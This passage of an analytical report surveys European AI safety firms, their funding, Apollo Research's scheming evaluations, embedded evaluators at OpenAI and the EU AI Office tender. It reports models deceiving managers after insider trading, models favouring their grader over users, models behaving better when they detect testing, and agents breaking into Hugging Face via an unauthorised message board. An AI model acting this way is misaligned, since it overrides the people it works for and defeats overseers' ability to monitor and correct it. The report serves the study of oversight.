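Safe Intelligence, also in London, tries to prove in advance that a model will behave correctly. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, started the company in 2021. Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025) announced a £4.15 million seed round led by Amadeus, with OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures also investing. Amadeus makes the same commercial argument as Geordie's investors. It believes banks and insurers keep complex models away from customers and regulated work because they fear the models will fail.

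Ordinary testing tries a sample of inputs, so a model can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input within a chosen range. Suppose a simple lending model doubles an applicant's income, subtracts three times the applicant's debts, and approves the loan if the result is at least 10, with all amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 20. If both figures might be wrong by up to $e$, the lowest possible score is:

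$$2(40-e)-3(20+e)=20-5e$$

The score stays at or above 10 as long as $e$ is no more than 2, so errors of up to €2,000 in each figure cannot change the decision. The bank knows this without testing the infinitely many combinations. The calculation also shows that errors of €3,000 can change the decision, for example with an income of €37,000 and debts of €23,000.

A neural network contains a huge number of such sums, with further operations between them, so exact answers take a lot of computation. Verifiers often use approximations instead. Suppose two parts of a network pass on the same number, between 0 and 1, and a third part subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each part will calculate a range of −1 to 1. It may then fail to prove that a safe model is safe, unless it divides the range from 0 to 1 into smaller pieces, which takes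 much more computation.

Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* gives the example of an autopilot landing an aircraft at sunset. A normal test might use the light of one sunset, while Safe Intelligence's software covers the full range of changes in light that a sunset could cause. It can also modify the model to make it less sensitive to those changes. According to the conference page for Cichra's talk *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*, the company has reported validating image-recognition models with up to 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The software's guarantee holds only under specified conditions.

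That is far smaller than the language models behind chatbots and agents, whose inputs are also harder to specify. A range of incomes or lighting conditions is easy to write down as numbers, but nobody knows how to define every message in which a customer might ask for an improper refund. When it raised its seed round, Safe Intelligence covered models for images and tables of data, and expected some of its techniques to apply to language models later. It offers stronger guarantees than White Circle or Geordie, but for a much narrower set of products.

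### How the European rounds compare

The companies, their investors or established news outlets have confirmed these European rounds from 2025 and 2026:

| Company | City | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Intelligence | London | February 2025 | £4.15 million | Amadeus Capital Partners | Formal verification of AI models |
| Geordie AI | London | September 2025 | $6.5 million | General Catalyst and Ten Eleven Ventures | Finding and governing AI agents |
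| White Circle | Paris | May 2026 | $11 million | Hummingbird | Runtime monitoring |
| Geordie AI | London | May 2026 | $30 million | Balderton Capital | Finding and governing AI agents |
| White Circle | Paris | December 2026 | $60 million | DST Global Partners | Runtime monitoring |

Smaller specialists are raising money too. Prolific North's *Fast-growing fintech lands £12m to tackle AI agent risk in financial services* (2026) reports that Aveni raised £12 million and will use it to launch a platform for banks, wealth managers and financial advisers, who want to monitor AI agents that deal directly with customers.

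Investors' interest has grown. White Circle's Series A was worth well over half as much as the ten start-ups on the Red River Insights list had raised in total by February 2026. But the five rounds in the table total only about $113 million, less than the $140 million that Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, raised in a single round led by Apax Digital in August 2026.

The company Alice spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to test AI. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and the Canadian developer Cohere before release. Alice also helps businesses set their own rules for AI and look for data leaks, so it competes with White Circle. It could use attacks it discovers while testing new models to protect its business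 customers, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million. On either estimate, investors value White Circle at least half as highly as Alice, although Alice has raised about four times as much money and has a much longer record. White Circle's valuation therefore depends heavily on future sales.

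It also has well-funded direct competitors. In July 2026 Onyx Security raised $113 million at a valuation of about $640 million for a product that controls companies' AI agents (Dina, 2026, *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents*). That round matches the combined total of the five in the table. The same month, Neo raised $100 million for a similar product from the American venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer (Constantin, 2026, *Neo exits stealth with $100M from a16z and Bessemer*).

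### Evidence that the products work

A buyer of monitoring software needs to know how many mistakes and attacks it catches, and how often it stops something harmless. Errors of the latter kind add up quickly with agents. If a monitor wrongly stops one step in 1,000, independently each time, and an agent takes 300 steps to finish a job, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

$$1-0.999^{300}\approx 26\%$$

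An error rate that hardly anyone would notice in a chatbot would interrupt a quarter of the agent's jobs.

Most of the figures that White Circle publicises measure other things. Its count of a billion requests shows that customers use the software, and its security certifications cover how it handles their data. Its research is more informative, but mainly about the models it monitors. In its KillBench study, White Circle asked 15 models to choose which of two fictional people should die. It ran more than a million experiments, varying details such as nationality, religion and phone brand, and found that these details affected the choices. When the models had to answer in a fixed format that other software could read, they refused much less often and showed more bias.

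Businesses commonly connect models to their systems through such formats, so KillBench is a good argument for checking models where companies use them. It does not test whether White Circle's software would catch the biased answers. Another White Circle benchmark, CircleGuardBench, compares models that moderate content, but White Circle also sells a product of this kind.

Geordie's most convincing evidence comes from its trial at Owkin. Comfort reports that the software found 327% more agents than Owkin had on its lists. The trial also uncovered leaked login credentials and confidential data that agents could expose. Owkin can check these findings itself, so they are more useful than a vendor's detection rate.

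Owkin also estimated, using its own method for pricing risk, that the trial had averted $12 million to $13 million of exposure. That figure deserves less weight because such estimates usually multiply the cost of an incident by its probability, which is largely a guess. The same $13 million could come from a 10% chance of losing $130 million or a 50% chance of losing $26 million. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the software. Geordie won the 2026 RSAC Innovation Sandbox, a prominent contest for cybersecurity start-ups, which suggests that specialists find the company promising, but winning does not show that its software reduces incidents.

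Formal verification is easier to check, because a proof is either valid or invalid. Researchers also compare the tools in a regular contest, most recently *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Runtime monitoring would benefit from a similar contest that uses attacks the vendors have not seen and scores false alarms. Until buyers have such results, they will struggle to tell a good monitor from a poor one, which is the first of the market barriers Frontier Economics identified.

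### Could developers' own safeguards replace them?

Frontier developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and large software companies have begun adding agent controls to products that businesses already buy. Kahn mentions Microsoft's Agent 365, ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and the governance features of OpenAI's Frontier platform. A company that already pays Microsoft may well prefer another Microsoft product to a contract with a 37-person start-up. Henry Comfort, Geordie's chief executive, told Kahn that the main threat to the company was that established suppliers might eventually use this advantage.

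Comfort replies that large businesses use agents from several suppliers, and each supplier has a reason to favour its own. Some are making it harder to connect their agents to other companies' data and tools. Geordie wants to be the neutral party that can see all of these agents, and Comfort compares it to Switzerland. The argument is reasonable as long as businesses mix suppliers, but it is much less persuasive for a company that buys everything from Microsoft.

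Shilov makes a different argument, that developers' safeguards are too general. Developers train models to refuse questions about drugs and biological weapons, but they cannot know a particular bank's policy on refunds. This is probably White Circle's strongest point, but it supports having rules specific to each customer more than it supports buying them from an independent company, since a developer could also let its customers write such rules.

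Shilov also told Nolan that developers have mixed incentives. In Shilov's account, they charge for the text a model reads and writes even when it refuses a request, so they gain little from blocking abuse earlier, and safety training can make a model worse at tasks such as coding. The first argument is weaker, because refusals are usually short and a scandal can cost a developer far more than it earns from them. A monitoring company that charged by the request would also earn more as traffic grew.

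Shilov's last objection is a question, "Why would you trust Anthropic to judge Anthropic's model outputs?" A second check is valuable when it fails for different reasons than the first. If the developer's safeguards miss 5% of attacks, an independent monitor misses 10%, and their failures are unrelated, together they would miss only 0.5%. If every attack that got past the safeguards also got past the monitor, customers would gain nothing from the second check. White Circle's checks also rely on AI models, so customers need evidence that those models have different weaknesses from the developer's safeguards.

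### Do these products reduce severe risks?

Severe risks from advanced AI include mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and models that escape human control. None of the four European companies mainly sells protection against these. In March 2026 White Circle's website listed 57 problems that its software could detect. Six had "leak" in their names, and others included inappropriate humour, brand policy violations and mismatched tone. A few, such as jailbreaking, illegal instructions and dangerous tool use, could cover severe cases, but the list did not mention biological weapons or models that deceive the people in charge of them.

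Aveni's platform focuses on agents that deal with financial firms' customers. Safe Intelligence works on systems that can kill people, including software for autonomous cargo aircraft, but these are specialised models, while most worries about severe risk concern general-purpose ones. Geordie comes closest in method, because it tracks what agents can access and intervenes while they act.

Founders can fairly reply that the same methods could work against both ordinary and severe failures. The same monitor might stop an agent from deleting a customer's database or breaking into another company's network. Comfort argues that the danger lies in what an agent decides to do between receiving an instruction and producing a result, so companies have to watch those decisions. Much research on controlling advanced AI starts from a similar idea. Commercial customers could pay to develop such tools,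 and their daily use would expose weaknesses that laboratory tests might miss.

This argument works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. A monitor protects only the systems it is installed on. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can choose a service without one, or download a model and run it privately. The developer's own safeguards apply to everyone who uses its service, so they matter more against misuse than anything White Circle can sell to a bank. Business customers' monitors also don't cover the models that developers use internally before release.

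Commercial demand also falls short when most of the damage would be to other people. Suppose a company worth €100 million uses an agent that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a cyberattack that does €10 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most €10,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

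## The view that safety firms should work with frontier developers

People who want safety firms to work with frontier developers worry mainly about models that only the developers' own staff can use. They think the worst failures would start inside a few mostly American companies, perhaps months before any customer sees a product. A European firm that wants to prevent those failures therefore has to persuade the developers to give it access.

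The argument for working with frontier developers is stronger because they are handing more of their own research to AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the London evaluator Apollo Research, reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who sits on Apollo's board, testified at the same hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he estimates a roughly 50% chance that AI will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. Staff would then rely on explanations written by AI to understand what was happening. If a model doing this work had a hidden goal, it might sabotage the training of its successor before anyone outside the company had seen either model.

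There is also an economic argument for outside specialists. Apollo Research points out that detecting deceptive models takes different skills from building them and doesn't help a developer distinguish its product from a competitor's. One outside firm can therefore employ the specialists and serve several developers. If a team costs €3 million a year and four developers share it equally, each pays €750,000 instead of funding its own team. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training than an outsider can learn, and that the arrangement only works if outside review becomes normal. If only one developer cooperates, it has to cover the full cost.

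### Apollo Research

Apollo started in May 2023 as a non-profit project under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers donations for projects without their own charitable status. Its first large backer was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which granted it $1,535,480 in June 2023 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*) and later added $2,178,700 for general support. White Circle raised about 16 times the two grants combined in its Series A alone.

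Apollo became known for work on scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived its users. The model played a stock trader, made an illegal trade on inside information and hid the reason from its managers. In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published the first evidence that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says the company ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025.

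Apollo Research's work on Claude Opus 4 shows both the value and the limits of this kind of testing. Apollo examined an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Later, with Anthropic's permission, which it needed, Apollo compared that version with the released one. The released version schemed about half as often when the testers gave the models no particular goal and no encouragement, but there was no significant difference when they pushed the models strongly towards a goal. Apollo is still unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious. It also admits that its tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its tendency to do so, so a low score might just mean that a model is bad at scheming.

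### From non-profit to company

Apollo Research was still asking for donations at the end of 2024. Thirteen months later, it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. Apollo says demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard for a non-profit to serve at scale. It also expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

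These reasons are plausible, but Apollo has not published revenue figures that would show how much of the demand comes from paying customers. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a firm that evaluates them depends heavily on each customer. Apollo plans to reduce this dependence by adding a product that many more companies could buy.

Apollo's monitoring tool, Watcher, is meant to catch dangerous behaviour by coding agents before it causes an incident. Apollo is starting with the companies that are furthest ahead in building or using agents. It intends to adapt its tools later for a broader market, where it will compete with monitoring companies that sell to ordinary businesses. It is betting that a tool designed for the most capable agents will still work on the next generation.

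To pay for this, Apollo raised a seed round led by 50Y, a San Francisco venture firm. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that investors wanted more shares than it was selling, but did not disclose the amount raised or the valuation. The new company also had to buy the intellectual property that donors had funded, and paid the non-profit the value estimated by an outside firm. Without this payment, investors would have benefited from charitable gifts for free. The non-profit will spend its remaining funds on purposes such as building up the field of evaluations. Philanthropic donors still fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

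Apollo Research, the best-known European evaluator of frontier models, then moved closer to its customers. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it announced an office in San Francisco with three people and a goal of at least ten by the end of the year. It also moved evaluations of current models to second priority, behind research into whether and how scheming will arise in future ones. Apollo reasoned that testing today's model cannot show what the next generation will do. By the autumn, though, it was arguing for a much more ambitious form of evaluation.

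Giskard, the French red-teaming company, has a more distant relationship with the developers. Its public benchmark Phare, which it created with Google DeepMind as a research partner, compares released models on problems such as false statements, bias and harmful answers. Testers can do this through the same interface that customers use, so they don't need a developer's agreement, and a hostile developer can't easily stop them. This gives Giskard more freedom than Apollo but much less information, because it cannot learn from Phare how a company trained a model or what the model did before release.

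### The European rule on outside evaluators

European law gives developers a reason to hire firms like Apollo. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. These providers can show compliance by following the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. The chapter singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Apollo's work on scheming falls under loss of control.

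Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, a developer that has signed the Code must have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to doing its own tests. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential business information they see. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the test, access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity or a version with most safeguards removed. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

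Under one of two exemptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable model it has already assessed. For example, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model might qualify if it scored no higher on the relevant tests and the developer had no other reason to expect more danger. This seems sensible, because repeating the same outside tests for every minor release would waste the time of the few experts, but it leaves the developer to make the comparison itself.

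The other exemption applies when a developer has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer may then go ahead without one, but must account for the resulting uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the rule. Each additional firm that can test for loss of control makes this exemption harder to use, which is a good argument for funding such firms even before they have many customers.

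A bigger gap is in when outsiders must evaluate a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires developers to assess systemic risks fully at least before they place a model on the market. During development, they must also run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training. But these tests "need not adhere to Appendix 3", which contains the rule on outside evaluators. A developer can therefore follow the Code while outsiders see the model only near the end of development, even though the chapter covers risks over the model's whole life.

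Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the full Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Samwald and colleagues point out that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Why a finished model is not enough

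In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. They coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Kokotajlo put their number at about a thousand.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that outsiders have been testing models too late. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, the version the developer is about to release. The failures behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the final version would have come after the damage. Apollo wants developers to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company during development with the same access as employees.

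Apollo gives three reasons why later tests fall short. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by setting up an unauthorised copy of itself. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what happens when they raise an alarm. Testers cannot learn about these procedures by questioning the model. Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

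A calculation shows how serious this last problem can be. Suppose a model tries to subvert its developer in one of every 10,000 tasks. For a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 runs:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{n}=0.95\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\approx 30{,}000$$

If the model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, the tester needs about 300,000 tests. The developer's staff may be giving the model millions of real tasks, and the company could have records of all of them. An evaluator inside the company could search these records for attempts the model made when it had no reason to suspect a test.

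The incident is strong evidence against relying on tests before release. It is weaker evidence for embedding evaluators with employee-level access, because OpenAI's own staff already had that access and the attack still happened. An outsider would have helped only by checking something the staff overlooked or raising a concern they had reasons to ignore. Apollo also has a commercial interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, since it wants to be one.

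There is better evidence that outsiders can learn a lot quickly once they are inside a developer. After the attack, two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another American safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents behaved. It states that, apart from cases it points out, OpenAI did not remove anything important to its conclusions. But the investigators were studying an incident that was already known, which is easier than finding one in advance.

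### Four claims to check

Apollo doesn't propose that embedded evaluators simply wander around looking for problems. They would test specific claims in a developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. For scheming, Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence. The materials that OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo give some idea of the evidence each would take:

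| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer | Training data, records of changes to the training, and versions of the model from different stages |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest no tendency to subvert | The model itself, the developer's earlier results, computing power and time |
| The model never attempted subversion while the developer's staff were using it | Records of internal use and of behaviour that monitors flagged |
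| Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion | The model's unedited reasoning and the monitoring systems |

An ordinary outside evaluator mostly works on the claim about evaluations and red teaming. The others depend on records that only the developer has.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI tested several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader, the system that scores its answers during training, favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. Testing only the last version could have revealed this preference, but not that it grew during training, which a developer would need to know to correct the training early.

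The claims are also hard to prove. A single confirmed case would disprove the one about internal use, but no search could fully prove it. Apollo's claim about detection has the same problem, because a model that reasons in a way humans can't follow would leave little for monitors to find. A careful evaluator can usually say only that it examined certain records with certain methods and found nothing, which is more reassuring the more the developer let it see.

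### Secrecy and delay

Developers have reason to limit access, because details of the training data or the model's design could help a competitor, and details of its safeguards could help an attacker. Before a release, some outside reviewers have had no access, some less than a week, and some more than 20 business days. More time lets them design tests for the particular model and rerun any that went wrong, but the developer may have to keep staff and computing power available and perhaps postpone the release.

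Evaluators also need to keep their tests confidential. If a developer can see the questions in a private test, it might train its next model on them, even by accident, and the score would no longer mean much. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that any solution has to protect both sides. AISI has been piloting secure enclaves with Anthropic to try to do this, at least for tests that can run on their own without anyone talking to the developer's staff.

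Apollo's simpler answer is to use a trusted reviewer. A developer might be unwilling to publish how it trained a model, but a third party could read the confidential material and report only whether it supports the developer's claim. Financial auditors similarly examine a company's books and publish a short opinion. Such a review would inform the public without revealing secrets, though the public would have to trust the reviewer.

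Embedding evaluators probably reduces delays but makes the developer's secrets harder to protect. Evaluators who follow a model through training can finish much of their work before the planned release date, but they also see future products, hear conversations and learn which ideas failed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses this with a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Each measure protects OpenAI's secrets or the integrity of the work, but together they make the job less attractive to a small evaluator that needs its staff elsewhere.

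### The pilot at OpenAI

In September 2026, the leaders of frontier developers called for a more controlled pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The argument over access seemed nearly settled, but Apollo warned that the commitment could achieve little if evaluators got too few resources or if nobody acted on their findings.

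OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo and three American organisations: METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining the four claims about subversion. For the first stage, OpenAI promised much more access than evaluators normally get: selected released and unreleased models, versions from different points in training, relevant training data, monitoring records, and conversations with its researchers.

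Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what Apollo may publish. Apollo will write two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how this affects what readers can judge.

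A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also leave an evaluator unable to describe a problem they know about.

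Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the pilot because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. But he argued that it fell short of the pledge that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September, after Anthropic had promised independent evaluators employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes Transluce's own access, which covers a handful of models for six weeks, as "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models are central to the case for embedding outside evaluators.

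Under a different arrangement, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Such a narrow scope can be useful if it covers the most important run and the evaluator is free to investigate whatever it finds.

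Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at an organisation called Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation.

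If Meinke is right, the pilot can uncover problems but can't offer much reassurance. Evidence that one part of training rewarded subversion would disprove the claim for the whole run, but finding none there would reveal little about the rest of the training and almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff use the model. The pilot has only just begun, and OpenAI could still widen its scope. Apollo could complain publicly only because it had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions, which evaluators of earlier models often lacked.

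### Access by law

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government would be able to block training that was too risky. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give evaluators a fixed period for their work.

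This goes further than Europe's Code of Practice, which developers can decline to sign and which leaves most testing during development to the developers themselves. An evaluator with a legal right of access would not have to bargain with each company over which parts of which models it could see, and would be less afraid of losing access after an unfavourable report. The details would matter, though, because a law could require "access" and still let the developer define it.

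A law alone would not produce enough evaluators. If five developers each needed a team as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, that would take 30 people to test for scheming, and more to test for risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks. Much of the work would have to be done on the developers' premises, as at OpenAI, and most frontier developers are in or near San Francisco. A London firm could win more of this business, but many of the evaluators would have to work in California.

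## The view that public bodies should pay for evaluation

Outside evaluators still need to be paid if a law lets them into a developer's offices. People who want public bodies to pay, so that developers don't choose their own examiners, start their argument from the economic idea of a public good.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. Knowledge of whether a model is dangerous is close to a public good. Suppose a good test of whether models help people make biological weapons costs €2 million to develop and is worth €300,000 to each of 20 governments. The test is worth €6 million to them in total, but it isn't worth enough to any one government to pay for it alone, and each would rather leave it to the others. A bank that wants a reliable chatbot has even less reason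 to buy the test. A developer would learn something from it, but a bad result could delay its product.

Tests for dangerous abilities are also hard to sell. If a company publishes its questions to attract customers, developers may train on them and attackers may learn from them. A government doesn't need to advertise, and it holds classified weapons information that most private testers cannot get.

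Philanthropists have paid for some of this work. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of AI agents. British and American government institutes later used several of the benchmarks it funded to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

AISI also builds its own tests. In December 2026, Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) covered one of its results. That result matters to every hospital and bank in Britain, but none of them would have paid for the test. The European Union has relied more on buying outside expertise.

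### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request changes. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability. The Commission needs specialists to do this well, so in 2025 it invited bids for "technical assistance for AI safety" (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032).

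The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total for the EU AI Office's tender on general-purpose AI safety monitoring as €9.08 million. The Commission published the call on 10 July 2025. A Romanian listing of the tender, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), estimates €9.33 million. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

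The Commission divided the work into six contracts, called lots. The first four match the four risks in the Code of Practice:

| Lot | Subject | Budget first announced | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
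| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

The entries for Lots 2 and 5 are based on a close match between the contractors' assignments and the lots' subjects. The winner of Lot 3 is unclear, which is unfortunate because that lot covers loss of control, the risk that Apollo Research and similar evaluators know best.

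European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out much the same tasks for all five risk lots. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to build a risk model, which breaks a disaster into steps. Suppose an amateur who wants to make a weapon has a 10% chance of planning it properly, then a 5% chance of obtaining the materials, and then a 20% chance of producing it. The chance of completing all three steps is:

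$$0.10\times0.05\times0.20=0.1\%$$

If an AI model raises the chance of good planning to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%. The AI Office could set a threshold at that level and require a developer whose model doubled the risk to add safeguards.

To find out whether a particular model crosses the threshold, the contractor then fits existing public tests into the risk model and writes new ones that stay private to the Commission. It also produces a standard procedure and a reporting template. The AI Office can order more complex work, such as red teaming or an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Regular briefings cover new models, incidents and safeguards.

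Uplift studies show why the size of the budget matters. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a task with the model's help, and 5 of another 50 complete it without. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in five. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, that would happen less than 1% of the time, but the study would cost roughly four times as much.

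Lot 6 is different because an agent needs something to act on, such as a simulated office computer. The contractor therefore supplies software, cloud infrastructure and a method for running many kinds of agent test.

FAR.AI, an American non-profit founded in 2022, leads the CBRN work for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, an American organisation specialising in biological threats, and SaferAI, a Paris organisation working on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) also lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for building the tests. SecureBio will supply its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write others to fill the gaps. It will also measure how human experts perform on the tests, because a model's score is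 hard to interpret without knowing what an expert such as a virologist would score.

*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), by the policy consultancy Technopolis Group, says the firm's contract runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

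Capgemini (2026), a large French IT consultancy, announced its selection on 5 November. It works with the consultancy Wavestone and with LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, adds that the programme could lead to mandatory technical audits of the most capable models before they go on the European market. Such audits would create far more work for evaluators than the tender.

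No European AI safety start-up leads any of the contracts whose leaders are known. Small firms are at a disadvantage in public tenders of this kind because bidders have to show past projects and handle a lot of paperwork. A company with ten employees usually needs a larger partner.

### European money and American expertise

The Commission has put an American organisation, FAR.AI, in charge of Lot 1, arguably the most sensitive of the six contracts. The amounts are limited, since Lot 1 made up about a fifth of the announced budget and FAR.AI shares that money with SaferAI and the British organisation GovAI. FAR.AI also earns something from Lot 4 as a subcontractor, but subcontractors do not normally receive most of a contract.

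The bigger loss to Europe may be the experience. Whoever spends three years building weapons-related tests for a regulator will be the natural candidate for the next contract, and much of that experience will now be gained in the United States. A European firm that wants to compete in 2029 will have to explain why it has done less of this work.

An American contractor could also come under political pressure at home if the AI Office used its findings to restrict an American model, though nothing suggests that this has happened. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter described an American executive order that threatened tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies, and reported pressure on the Commission over the Code of Practice.

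The argument for hiring these specialists is that they were ready to do the work. SecureBio (2026) calls this its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A less experienced European contractor might have spent much of the three years catching up while the models kept improving. Sharing specialists may also make it easier for American and European officials to compare results, although both could then miss the same dangers.

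I expect the Commission to get better tests this way in the short run. If it also wants a European industry, it could require the next lead contractor to train European staff or give European partners a larger share of the technical work.

### British contracts and grants

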